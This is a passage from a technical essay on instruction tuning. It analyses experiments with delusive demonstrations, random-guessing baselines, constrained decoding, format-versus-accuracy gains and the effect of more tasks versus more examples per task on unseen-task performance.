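The model's prompts contained false statements, but the training targets were correct in all three versions, so training never rewarded the model for making such statements. The experiment therefore doesn't show what training on wrong answers would do.

Kung and Peng tested all three models on unseen tasks, first with a correct demonstration in the prompt and then with a delusive one. They repeated the training with 10, 20, 50, 200 and 800 examples per task and scored the models by ROUGE-L over classification and generative tasks together.

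When test prompts contained correct demonstrations, the model trained on delusive examples scored almost the same as the one trained on correct demonstrations, as long as training used no more than 50 examples per task. From 200 examples per task, training on correct demonstrations gave a slight advantage. More data also meant more updates to the weights, because Kung and Peng always made six passes through the data in batches of 128. With 756 tasks, that is about 350 updates at 10 examples per task, 1,800 at 50 and 28,000 at 800. The slight advantage might therefore need more varied data or just more updates.

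Kung and Peng take the near-equality as evidence that instruction tuning may teach only superficial patterns. The result shows that a model of this size can get most of the benefit of tuning without correct demonstrations. But the model could still have learned mappings from inputs to outputs, because it had thousands of correct targets to learn them from.

### Delusive examples at test time

When the test prompts contained delusive examples, the scores of all three models fell. This appears to contradict Min and colleagues. To find which tasks were responsible, Kung and Peng examined the models trained on correct demonstrations, and found six tasks on which scores fell by more than 20 points. Five of them are word analogies. In one, the model must name the container for an item, given another item and its container. For example, the answer to "soda : can. water : ?" is "bottle". The other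 analogies concern causes and consequences, travel, ways of handling objects, and the rooms where people keep containers. In the sixth task, the model must give a topic related to a given fact, such as "pollution harms" for the fact that pesticides cause pollution.

Min and colleagues had tested only classification and multiple choice, so the two results don't conflict. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) reports more broadly that wrong demonstrations significantly reduce performance on generation tasks, whereas earlier studies had found classification fairly robust to them.

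The metric may be part of the reason. A one-word answer to an analogy scores either 0 or 100 on ROUGE-L, whereas a flawed sentence usually shares some words with the reference and gets partial credit. The same disturbance will therefore look worse on analogies than on summarisation.

Another possible reason is that an output in an open-ended task can be wrong in more than one way. A demonstration that labels a happy review "negative" still shows a permitted answer. But if a delusive example in the container task answered "wet" for water, it would pair the item with the wrong word and also suggest that the answer should be a property, not a container. The task has no list of labels to correct that impression. A fair test needs outputs that are wrong for their inputs but still typical of the task. These are hard to produce, which Min and colleagues gave as a reason for leaving generation out.

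The delusive examples have other flaws as test material. Some of the collection's negative examples break the required format, such as "(A)" where the task requires "A". Unless Kung and Peng removed such cases, their delusive examples sometimes get the format wrong as well as the mapping. Negative examples can also have different inputs from the positive ones, which can itself affect performance. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), rewording the inputs of demonstrations while keeping the demonstrations correct substantially reduced performance in some settings, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

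Another problem is that a single demonstration can show only one label. On entailment datasets, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports that three of four recent models did best when their one demonstration had the entailment label. A delusive example usually shows a different label from the correct one, so on classification tasks some of the change in score could come from which label the model saw rather than whether that label was correct. This matters less for the analogies, where the correct answer to one item is rarely the correct answer to another.

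### Did the models learn to ignore demonstrations?

The model trained with delusive examples still scored lower when demonstrations were wrong than when they were right, so it had not learned to ignore them. One might expect it to have done so and relied on the definition instead, because the delusive examples never helped it predict the target.

The model trained on delusive examples did better at test time with correct demonstrations, even though it had never seen correct ones during tuning. This also counts against the possibility that it learned to treat demonstrations as counterexamples, a strategy that the training would have rewarded. In a two-label task, a demonstration that is reliably wrong reveals the right answer by elimination, so a model that had learned this strategy well would have done better with delusive examples than with correct ones.

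The training may still have weakened the model's reliance on demonstrations without ending it. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in small transformers trained from scratch to infer a linear function from input-output pairs. Models trained with noisy outputs coped better with very noisy outputs at test time. The parallel is loose because their noise was random and affected the values the models learned to predict. Their prompts also contained up to 100 pairs, so random errors partly cancel out, which cannot happen with a single wrong demonstration. If a weaker version of the effect occurred in Kung and Peng's experiment, delusive examples at test time should have hurt performance less for the model trained on them than for the model trained on correct demonstrations.

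### Where the ability to use demonstrations comes from

Perhaps delusive training left the ability intact because the model had already acquired it in pretraining. The model tuned without demonstrations supports this, since its score also fell when the test demonstration was wrong, and its sensitivity to demonstrations must have come from somewhere other than tuning. Work by Halawi and colleagues suggests how this might happen inside a model. They decoded the output of GPT-J's intermediate layers to get its predictions partway through the computation. When the demonstrations were consistently false, the first 16 layers alone gave the right answer 47.7% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the full model. Much of the loss came from attention heads in the later layers, components that use information from earlier parts of the prompt. Some of these heads copy the labels of earlier inputs of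 the same class. Instruction-tuned versions of three models also did better when stopped early, so tuning evidently hadn't removed the problem.

But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because tuning with demonstrations makes a large difference to how much a model gains from them. Wang and colleagues also tested their 3-billion-parameter models on kinds of prompt other than the one each was trained with. All the demonstrations in these prompts were correct, and the scores are ROUGE-L on unseen tasks:

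| Training prompts | Tested with definition only | Tested with definition and one demonstration | Tested with definition and two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 43.8 | 46.4 |
| Definition and one demonstration | 42.2 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Definition and two demonstrations | 42.1 | 52.4 | 54.3 |

The model tuned with one demonstration gained 10.2 points from a correct demonstration, while the model tuned on definitions alone gained nothing. So tuning either teaches models to benefit from demonstrations or, when it leaves them out, suppresses an ability they already had. If models needed to see correct pairings in training, Kung and Peng's model trained on delusive examples should have fallen well behind, but it didn't. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting used to prompts that contain a demonstration, whether or not it is correct. This is a guess based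 on comparing models of two sizes, but it fits both sets of results.

Wrong demonstrations may also have done so little harm because the training targets were correct. Even with 10 examples per task, the model was trained on more than 7,000 correct answers. Following a false demonstration would have made these answers less likely, so the loss discouraged it. This surely explains part of the result on the training tasks. It explains less on unseen tasks, for which the model never received a target and could rely only on skills that carried over, such as judging sentiment or answering briefly.

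Correct demonstrations may also have taught the model less than expected. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation and similar tasks, with correct demonstrations in the prompt. When they picked the demonstrations at random, the models used them steadily less as training went on, apparently because a random example seldom helps with the current sentence. Kung and Peng's correct demonstrations have the same weakness. Each task has only about three of them for all its training instances, so a demonstration rarely resembles the instance that follows. If neither correct nor delusive examples were useful enough to attend to, the two models would end up similar.

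However, this account doesn't fit the results of the sweep. If random demonstrations become less useful with more training, the advantage of correct ones should not first appear at 200 examples per task, as it did. Malu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of task, so their model could gradually rely more on its weights and less on the prompt. A model can't do this to the same extent on unseen tasks.

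A single demonstration can add a lot even when the prompt already contains a definition. In the table above, adding one demonstration to the definition in both training and testing raised the score by 7.4 points, from 45.0 to 52.4. Adding a second raised it by only another 1.9. In their survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) also cite a finding that tuned models rely heavily on demonstrations and may even disregard the definition when both are available.

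A more careful version is that the *correct answer* in the demonstration adds little, because the definition already states the mapping and a delusive example shows the form just as well. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* offers some support for this, finding that more detailed task descriptions made models less sensitive to wrong labels. But the analogy tasks are hard to explain this way. In the container task, the definition specifies that the answer should be the right container for the item, and the input includes a correct pair, "soda : can", yet a wrong demonstration still lowers the model's score by more than 20 points. If the definition makes the demonstration's answer redundant, it apparently does so only during training.

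### An experiment that could separate these explanations

These explanations can all be true at once. The idea that the ability comes from pretraining explains the drop at test time, while the other two explain the lack of harm in training. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would first need cleaner wrong demonstrations. They could make these by swapping the outputs of correct demonstrations with those of other instances of the same task, which would keep the inputs the same and the outputs typical of the task. In a classification task, using several demonstrations per prompt would allow all the labels to appear.

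Researchers could then tune copies of one base model with correct demonstrations, swapped ones or none, each with and without definitions in the prompts. The target answers in training would all stay correct. They would test the base model and every tuned copy with both correct and swapped demonstrations. Since a base model often fails to answer in the right format, they should compare the probabilities the models assign to the correct answer, as Kossen and colleagues did, rather than the generated text. The test set should include a task that pretraining could not have covered, so that recognising a familiar task isn't enough to answer correctly.

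If the ability comes from pretraining, the base model should already do worse with swapped demonstrations than with correct ones, and the gap should be similar after every kind of tuning. The copies tuned without a definition would show whether definitions matter, because the demonstrations are their only statement of the task. Training these copies on swapped demonstrations should do real harm if definitions had been making up for the swaps, but little harm if the correct targets had protected the model.

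A test devised by Malu and colleagues could track the change during training. It puts a paraphrase of the test input among the demonstrations and shuffles the answers, which pairs the paraphrase with a wrong answer. A model that uses the pairing will tend to give that wrong answer, one that copies indiscriminately may give any answer in the prompt, and one that relies on its weights will give the right answer. Researchers could run this test at 10, 20, 50, 200 and 800 examples per task. If the late advantage of correct demonstrations comes from learning to use the pairing, the copy tuned on them should give the paraphrase's wrong answer more often as the number of examples grows, and the copy tuned on swapped demonstrations should not.

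## How much of the gain random guessing explains

Instruction tuning raises scores a great deal even when the definitions only list the labels or the demonstrations are wrong. To find out how much a model could gain without reading its inputs, Kung and Peng built a baseline that picks at random from each task's permitted answers. It gets 42.65% exact match on the unseen classification tasks because many of them have only two or three labels. On one task with 47 labels, which involves sorting chatbot scenarios into domains such as pizza orders and bus schedules, random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

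The untuned T5 model does far worse than guessing. Only 27% of its answers are in the output space, and its exact match is 12.78%. Tuning on a single example per task raises format correctness to 97% and exact match to 43%, almost exactly what guessing scores. With 200 examples per task, exact match reaches 52%. (One example per task still means 756 examples in all, each showing an answer in the required form.)

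Models also learned format first in an experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers instead of giving it targets to copy. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded only for the format of its mathematical solutions improved as quickly for the first 15 steps as one rewarded for correct answers. It then barely improved, even after 100 steps.

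### Accuracy among valid answers

An answer can match the reference exactly only if it is in the output space, so

exact match = format correctness × accuracy among valid answers

Dividing exact match by format correctness therefore shows how often the model is right when it gives a permitted answer. For untuned T5, this is 12.78 / 0.27, or about 47%. After tuning on one example per task, it is 43 / 0.97, or about 44%. If accuracy among valid answers had stayed at 47%, better formatting alone would have brought exact match to 46%, three points more than the tuned model scored. On these figures, tuning on one example per task taught the model to answer in the right form but did not measurably improve its choice of answer.

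Constrained decoding offers a check on this method. It blocks every continuation that can't lead to a permitted label, so all the model's answers are valid. Kung and Peng applied it to T0 and to their own T5 model after tuning on 10 examples per task, which they call Tk-Instruct after the model of Wang and colleagues. For both, the ratio comes within 1.4 points of the measured score:

| Model | Format correctness | Exact match | Exact match ÷ format correctness | Exact match, constrained |
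|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.65 | 42.65 | – |
| T5, untuned | 27 | 12.78 | 47 | not reported |
| T5, one example per task | 97 | 43 | 44 | not reported |
| Tk-Instruct, 10 examples per task | 96.23 | 44.29 | 46.0 | 47.12 |
| T0 | 64.61 | 34.03 | 52.7 | 51.31 |

The estimate for untuned T5 is much less reliable, because it uses only the 27% of answers that were valid, and these may come mostly from easier tasks. Suppose a model guesses on two tasks, one with two labels and one with ten. On the first, half its answers are valid and half of those are right. On the second, a tenth are valid and a tenth of those are right. Its average exact match is 13% and its average format correctness is 30%, so the ratio is 43%. Guessing at random but always giving a valid label would score 30% on average. The ratio is higher because most of the valid answers come from the two-label task.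 T5's 47% could be inflated in the same way, so it doesn't show that the untuned model beat chance or that tuning made it worse.

Following each answer separately would be sounder than dividing averages. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, did this for demonstrations in the prompt. They ran four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets, with and without five demonstrations, and sorted the changes. Applied to tuning, and with all invalid answers in one group, their accounting would look like this for N test items:

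gain = (newly valid and right − formerly right, now invalid) / N + (wrong to right − right to wrong) / N

The second bracket covers only answers that were valid both times. Long and colleagues found that demonstrations improved results mostly by making more answers valid. Among answers that were already valid, demonstrations corrected many but made a similar number wrong. Many answers can therefore change while the average stays the same, and many might also have changed in the step from 47% to 44%.

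The first bracket is still hard to interpret, because a newly valid answer may be right either because the model guessed well or because it knew the answer all along and had phrased it badly. To avoid this problem, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured separately how well models kept to the valid answers and how well they chose among them. For each multiple-choice question, they added up the probability a model gave to all the listed options, then checked which option it ranked highest. One demonstration that included the options greatly increased the total for all six models. Accuracy stayed fairly flat as they added demonstrations, so a model can learn what counts as an answer without getting better at choosing the right one. Two of the untuned models were most accurate with the prompt format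 that gave the options the least probability.

### From scoring like a guesser to being one

Guessing would raise exact match from 12.78% to 42.65%, or by about 30 points. Tuning on 200 examples per task raises it by 39. Guessing can therefore match about three quarters of the gain, which supports Kung and Peng's cautious conclusion that most of the improvement may come from learning the output format. The stronger claim, that tuned models are just guessing, needs a longer argument:

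1. Picking at random from the permitted answers scores 42.65%.
2. After tuning on one example per task, the model scores 43%.
3. A model that used its inputs to choose between the answers would score clearly higher than a guesser.
4. So the model doesn't use its inputs to choose, and is guessing.

The two scores are measured, but interpreting them relies on the weak assumption that using the input always raises a model's score. When the task is to pick the implausible middle of a story, a model that understood the stories perfectly but always picked the sensible middle would score zero. If it scored 100% on another two-label task, its average would be 50%, the same as a random guesser's, even though it based every answer on the input.

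Such successes and failures are unlikely to cancel almost exactly over dozens of tasks. But they could be less extreme, and scores for individual tasks could settle the question. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out that guessing produces a range of scores, because its accuracy follows a binomial distribution. With 100 items and two labels, the standard deviation is 5 points, and a guesser gets 60 or more right about 3% of the time. Over 50 such tasks, we should expect one or two scores that high by luck. A score of 80 or 20 would be strong evidence that the model responds to the input.

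The averages are enough to reject pure guessing once there is more training data. If a guesser answered 50 two-label tasks with 100 items each, its overall score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. A score of 43% is well within that range of the baseline, while 52% is far outside it. To express how far the model has got, let c be the score from guessing and s the model's score, and suppose that the model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses the rest. Then

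s = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

For 200 examples per task, k is (52 − 42.65) / (100 − 42.65), or about 16%, so the model's score is about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect. A perfect score is a slightly harsh standard, since even a model trained on the test tasks would make mistakes. If the highest attainable score were 80%, the share would be 25%. Either way, tuning taught the model something beyond the list of answers or helped it use something it already knew, but the model was still far from doing these tasks reliably.

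### Generative tasks and larger models

Generative tasks have no list of answers to guess from, so learning the output space can't explain a good title or a correctly rewritten question the way it explains a score of 43% on classification. But Wang and colleagues also tested another simple strategy, copying the input, which scored 14.2 ROUGE-L over all the English test tasks. Its average on the generative tasks alone must be higher, because copying the input is nearly useless when the answer is a label. Kung and Peng's model, tuned on 10 examples per task, scored 42.16 on generative tasks. Until someone scores copying on exactly those tasks, it's hard to tell how much of that score reflects skill at the tasks.

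Another objection, which has some merit, is that a model with 770 million parameters is too small to represent instruction tuning in general. LLaMA-7B, tuned with the original definitions, reached 59.19% on classification, which by the formula above is 29% of the way from chance to perfect. Even so, guessing could match 70% of LLaMA's gain, because LLaMA scored only 4.40% before tuning.

The simplified definitions also look less effective after subtracting chance. LLaMA scored 56.61% after tuning on them, which preserved about 95% of its total gain, but random guessing would achieve most of that gain. The original definitions beat guessing by 16.5 points, and the simplified ones preserved 14.0 of those points, or about 84%. That is still a lot for a list of labels and one demonstration, but the full definition matters more than the total gain suggests.

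Recent work on reinforcement learning finds large format gains in 7-billion-parameter models too. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four released models, trained with rewards for correct mathematical answers, with their base models. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, publicly available scoring programs showed an average improvement of 22.5 points. These programs mostly look first for an answer inside a special box. A program that read both boxed answers and answers stated in the text showed an improvement of only 4.0 points on the same outputs, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. For example, one base model ended a response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and got no credit, while its trained successor put the same B in a box.

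These base models often had the right answer already, and training improved how they presented it. A large format gain is therefore as compatible with a model that knew the answers before training as with one that is guessing. Lyu found that format accounted for just 2.1% of the gain in the only 32-billion-parameter pair that showed one. That base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked to, which left little formatting for training to fix. The pair's training recipe was also different, so the result can't show that size was the reason for the small share.

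### How constrained decoding reverses a ranking

Tk-Instruct scored 44.29% on ordinary exact match, while T0 scored 34.03%, which is below the score for random guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to the permitted labels, T0 rose to 51.31% and Tk-Instruct only to 47.12%, putting T0 about four points ahead.

Suppose the labels are "cause" and "effect", and a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "because", 0.25 to "cause", 0.05 to "effect" and the rest to other words. Without constrained decoding, it answers "because" and scores zero. Constrained decoding removes every option except the two labels and rescales their probabilities to 0.83 and 0.17, so the model answers "cause".

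About 35% of T0's answers were invalid, and the constraint added 17 points to its accuracy. If T0 always picks the most probable next word, blocking invalid words doesn't change answers that were already valid, so nearly half of the invalid answers must have become correct. That share is close to T0's accuracy on the answers that were valid without the constraint, which suggests that T0 had much the same ability on the questions where its answers were invalid.

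T0's training may explain its trouble with labels. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced T0, its developers removed prompts that required counting or numerical indexing, whereas many of the test tasks here expect answers such as "1" or "2". They also tested T0 by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so in those tests it never had to write out a label unaided. Wang and colleagues avoided that kind of scoring because they considered free generation more realistic, so the two evaluations measure different things.

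The reversal doesn't show that T0's training was better. Kung and Peng probably used the 11-billion-parameter version of T0, since its overall score of 32.28 ROUGE-L matches the 32.3 that Wang and colleagues reported for that version. That would make it about 14 times as large as the Tk-Instruct model, which had trained on only 10 examples per task. With 200 examples per task, Tk-Instruct scored 52% without any constraint, slightly more than T0 scored with one. Tk-Instruct also remained far ahead on generative tasks, 42.16 to 27.36, because constraining the labels has no effect on them.

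### What a fair comparison needs

Constrained decoding might seem to risk making a model worse by forcing it off its preferred path. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the correct answer is among those allowed. If Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens (words or parts of words) at step t along the correct answer y\*, then

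P(y\* with the constraint) = P(y\* without it) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Every Zₜ is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and attributed most of the apparent harm from constraints to differences in the prompts and formats being compared.

The constraint also helps random guessing, which scores 42.65% under it, so researchers should compare constrained scores with that figure rather than with zero. T0 scores 8.7 points above chance, and Tk-Instruct scores 4.5 points above it.

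Constrained decoding can also pick a label that the model gives a low probability. Suppose the labels are "entailment" and "not entailment", and the model's most likely answer is "not sure". The constraint allows "not" and then forces "entailment", even if "not entailment" was very unlikely. Comparing the probabilities of whole labels avoids this, but *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wrong option can then win because the model splits its probability between synonyms, such as "computer" and "PC", when only "computer" is on the list. Wiegreffe and colleagues give a test for when this can't change the result. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the remaining 0.1 could not change the winner even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up.

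No single scoring method is reliable, so it helps to score the same outputs in more than one way. Lyu recommends naming the program that extracts the answers, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's output, and rescoring the stored outputs with a second program. On one set of outputs, changing only the program turned a reported gain of 30.6 points into a loss of 1.8 points.

Results also depend on the prompt. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models consistently beat their tuned versions on grade-school mathematics when they had to reason step by step without worked examples. The tuned models matched or beat the base models only when the prompt included examples. If researchers try many prompts and report the best score, they should compare it with the best score from the same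 number of random guessers. Yauney and Mimno calculate that on a two-label task with 100 items, the best of ten random guessers will score 57.5% on average.

A more drastic control is to train every model on the test task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from knowing the format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) develops a version that needs no separate training set. Training on the test task makes sense for comparing models' general abilities, but it is poorly suited to studying instruction tuning, where the question is what a model can do on a task it hasn't practised.

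The most useful missing number for that question is untuned T5's score with constrained decoding. If it were about 43%, the nine further points at 200 examples per task would reflect better choices between the labels. If it were already 52%, the whole gain from tuning would come from learning the output format, even though the tuned model was doing more than guessing.

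## Varying the number of examples per task

A model can learn from a single labelled review that "negative" is a permitted answer, but a model starting from nothing would need many reviews to learn to tell good ones from bad. Varying the number of examples per task can therefore help show what a model learns from tuning. If scores stop rising after a few examples per task, the model probably didn't learn each input-output mapping from scratch. If they keep rising, it is learning something that a few examples can't convey.

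The effect of adding examples per task is harder to interpret on unseen tasks, because all the extra examples belong to other tasks. A model may keep improving on its training tasks for a long time without improving on the test tasks. An early plateau could mean that the model learned only output formats, that it already knew the mappings from pretraining, or that it quickly learned to follow instructions in general. It helps to compare the effect of more examples per task with the effect of more tasks.

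### More tasks or more examples of each

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) tuned BART-base (140 million parameters) on a 61-task predecessor of Super-NaturalInstructions. They varied the number of training tasks, drew five random sets of tasks for each number, and tested on six unseen tasks. Training on more tasks improved performance when the prompts included instructions, but brought no real improvement when they didn't. In a related comparison on twelve unseen tasks, full instructions raised the ROUGE-L score from 13 to 32.

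The model may have learned to follow instructions from this result, with more tasks giving it more practice, or it may have learned only to use the labels that instructions contain. The largest gain came on classification, where a model without instructions is not given the labels a new task permits. That model scored 0, a one-sentence prompt raised the score to 7, and adding the task definition raised it to 50. A definition usually supplies both the labels and the rule for choosing between them, so the gain is consistent with either explanation.

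Wei and colleagues compared adding new tasks to the training data with adding new wordings of the same tasks. They held out three clusters of tasks for testing and added the other seven to the training data one at a time. Average performance rose with each addition except the sentiment cluster, and it had not levelled off by the seventh. They then trained on all seven clusters and varied the number of datasets per cluster and instruction templates per dataset. Going from one dataset per cluster to four improved performance by almost 10%. Going from one template to four or ten made little difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four datasets. Every model trained for 30,000 steps, so the models with more datasets did not train for longer.

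Wang and colleagues varied both the number of tasks and the number of examples per task, using a 3-billion-parameter T5. Each time they multiplied the number of training tasks by a given factor, the score on unseen tasks rose by about the same amount, up to the full 757 tasks. Adding examples per task stopped helping at 64. Multiplying either number by ten enlarges the training set equally, but beyond 64 examples per task, only adding tasks helped. The amount of training data alone therefore can't explain the benefit of more tasks.

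More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A 770-million-parameter T5 tuned on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model tuned on 128 tasks (48.4). Wang and colleagues' larger tuned models consistently scored higher than their smaller ones. Wei and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models at each size and found that tuning lowered performance on held-out tasks for their models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They suggest that learning roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Kung and Peng found after tuning a much smaller T5 on 756 tasks.

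Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Kung and Peng's model had to write out its answers. According to Wang and colleagues, Wei and colleagues instead scored classification by comparing the probabilities of the permitted options. That method doesn't penalize an untuned model for answering in the wrong format, so learning the right format through tuning doesn't raise the score. Perhaps small models mainly learn the format from tuning, and their gains disappear when the scoring ignores it.

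None of these experiments fully separates learning a task's rule from learning which answers are permitted. A new classification dataset introduces a new rule and often a new set of labels. A model that had only learned to find the permitted answers in the prompt would therefore also benefit from training on more varied prompts.

### Rewriting strings with invented rules

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem with a task that has no short list of answers. The model receives a rule x → y and a string z, and must replace the leftmost occurrence of x in z with y. Take the rule aa → bac and the string "caaba":

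1. Reading from the left, "aa" first appears at the second letter, which divides the string into c, aa and ba.
2. Replacing the middle part with "bac" gives c, bac and ba.
3. The answer is "cbacba".

In the main experiments, the strings were 50 letters long and the patterns to replace were 20. Each rule counts as one instruction, and the strings the model applies it to are that instruction's examples.

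Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with GPT-2's architecture from random weights, so it had no knowledge from pretraining. The rules are also arbitrary, so such knowledge would not have supplied the answers. Pretraining might teach a model that glowing reviews count as "positive", but not that "aa" should become "bac", because that answer depends entirely on the rule and the string in the prompt. Learning only that the answer must be a string of letters would not help either, because there are far too many possible strings to guess from.

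Zhang and colleagues fixed the training set at a million examples. With I rules and S examples of each,

I × S = 1,000,000

so training on more rules meant fewer examples of each. They tested every model on 100,000 examples with rules it had never seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even though they had more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, and the change came abruptly at around 400. With 100,000 rules there were only ten examples of each on average, and the models still generalised. Since all the models made 50 passes through a training set of the same size, those that succeeded had no more training than those that failed.

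An early plateau in performance as examples per task increase is therefore compatible with learning to follow instructions. The successful models could not have learned the new mappings beforehand or picked the answers from a list. They had learned a general operation and took the details from the prompt. With too few rules, a network may have been able to learn each one separately, though Zhang and colleagues give no theoretical explanation for the threshold.

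The contrast is clearer when the task allows a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues added examples in which the string did not contain the pattern, so the right answer was the string itself. Models trained on few rules then returned every input unchanged. If half the test items were of this kind, such a model would score 50% without applying a rule. Models had to be trained on about 400 rules before they also made the replacements correctly.

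Models trained on many rules still failed to generalise to other kinds of rules if the training rules were all alike. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on patterns with repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc". These models could apply new rules of the same kind but scored zero on rules with less repetition. Models trained on repeated, periodic and mirrored patterns together could generalise to unrestricted rules, but never with 500 rules or fewer.

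The variety of the examples mattered too. In one experiment, the test strings contained the pattern between one and 20 times. Models trained on 1,000 rules scored 41% when every training string contained the pattern once, and 94% when the training strings contained it 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. Extra examples can evidently help when they include a new kind of input. If performance plateaus as a task gets more examples, that may be partly because the examples are similar to each other.

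Pretrained models showed a similar pattern on harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters through the alphabet. When trained on few different instructions, the model handled only the sentences that needed no change. With 9,000 instructions, halving the number of examples evenly did no harm, although it left only about two per instruction. In *Only-IF* (2024), a later version of the work, Zhang, Wang and Charton fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to apply stated algebraic rules, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), to complicated expressions. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, training on more rules again produced better results on unseen rules.

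Applying the threshold of 400 to ordinary instruction tuning would be a mistake. The string rules all require the same operation, whereas the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions range from entailment to title generation. Wang and colleagues also found that performance rose steadily with more tasks, with no sudden jump. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that a network *can* learn to follow instructions from few examples of each instruction, but a T5 model tuned on real tasks may still have learned something simpler.

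### Practice on the task itself

The early plateau has to be reconciled with results from researchers who trained and tested on the same task. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, examined the idea that a model gains almost all its abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches style and format. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families separately on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Training sets ranged from 100 examples to the whole dataset, which for mathematics meant 7,500. In each case, performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

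P = a × D^(1/b)

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on grade-school mathematics, the fitted values were a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. The fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. There is no sign of a plateau at 64 examples.

Gains that follow a power law can still be small. For the same model on coding, b was 23.43, so a tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by only 1.10. The curve rises from about 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000, which many people would call levelling off.

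The team also used GPT-4o to classify the wrong answers by type of error. Format errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall up to the full training set. The total number of errors tracked reasoning errors more closely than format errors; for mathematics, the r² values were 0.98 and 0.93. That difference is weak evidence, since each r² is based on one base model and three fine-tuned versions of it. The error counts are more persuasive, because a model that already formats its answers correctly can't improve further through better formatting.

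*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes a similar split between the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in OLMo-2-1B, a base model with a billion parameters. A little fine-tuning on form alone was enough for the model to learn it, and reinforcement learning then improved the model's reasoning.

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two training sets of 1,000 examples each. Llama-3-8B scored 46.5% on mathematics after training on mathematics problems, but only 14.7% after training on a curated set of general chat examples. GPT-4o still preferred the chat-trained model's responses to the mathematics questions 84.4% of the time, so a judge that rewards style can miss most of the accuracy gained from training on examples of the task.

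These findings don't contradict Wang and colleagues', because the extra examples came from the task on the test. Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, connect the two. They took Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, already tuned on 757 tasks, and trained it further on the 119 test tasks:

| Further training examples from each test task | ROUGE-L |
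|---|---|
| None | 54.30 |
| Up to 200 | 70.40 |
| Up to 1,000 | 73.14 |
| All, about 3,150 on average | 74.68 |

The model could therefore improve beyond its plateau on unseen tasks. Two hundred examples of the task being tested added 16 points, whereas further examples of other tasks had added almost nothing. Examples beyond the first 200 continued to help a little.

This counts against the view that a tuned model fully knows the unseen tasks and needs only the format. The model had already practised giving short answers on hundreds of tasks and received a definition and two demonstrations for each new one, but it still had a lot to learn. Some of that may have been dataset conventions, such as the usual length of a title. Still, the best explanation of the plateau is probably that a task's later examples mostly teach things specific to that task. A few examples seem to be enough to teach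 what carries over to other tasks, whether that is the answer format or the habit of consulting the instructions.

### More examples also mean more updates

Experiments on the number of examples usually change the amount of training as well. During training, the model's weights change once per batch of examples. With T tasks, n examples per task, E passes through the data (epochs) and B examples per batch, the number of updates is

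U = T × n × E / B

Exact match rose from 43% with one example per task to 52% with 200. If Kung and Peng used their usual six epochs and batches of 128 throughout, the number of training updates also rose, from about 35 to about 7,100. The model may have improved because it saw a wider range of examples or because it trained for longer.

Raghavendra and colleagues' results have a milder form of the same weakness. They always trained for three epochs but used larger batches for larger datasets. On mathematics, the smaller models received about 150 updates with 100 examples and about 1,400 with 7,500.

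The confound is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' plateau. They trained for two epochs in batches of 16, so 64 examples from each of 757 tasks took about 6,000 updates, and larger numbers of examples took more. The score stayed flat as both examples and updates increased. More examples could have helped only if longer training did equal harm, for example by overfitting the model to its training tasks, a risk Wang and colleagues mention.

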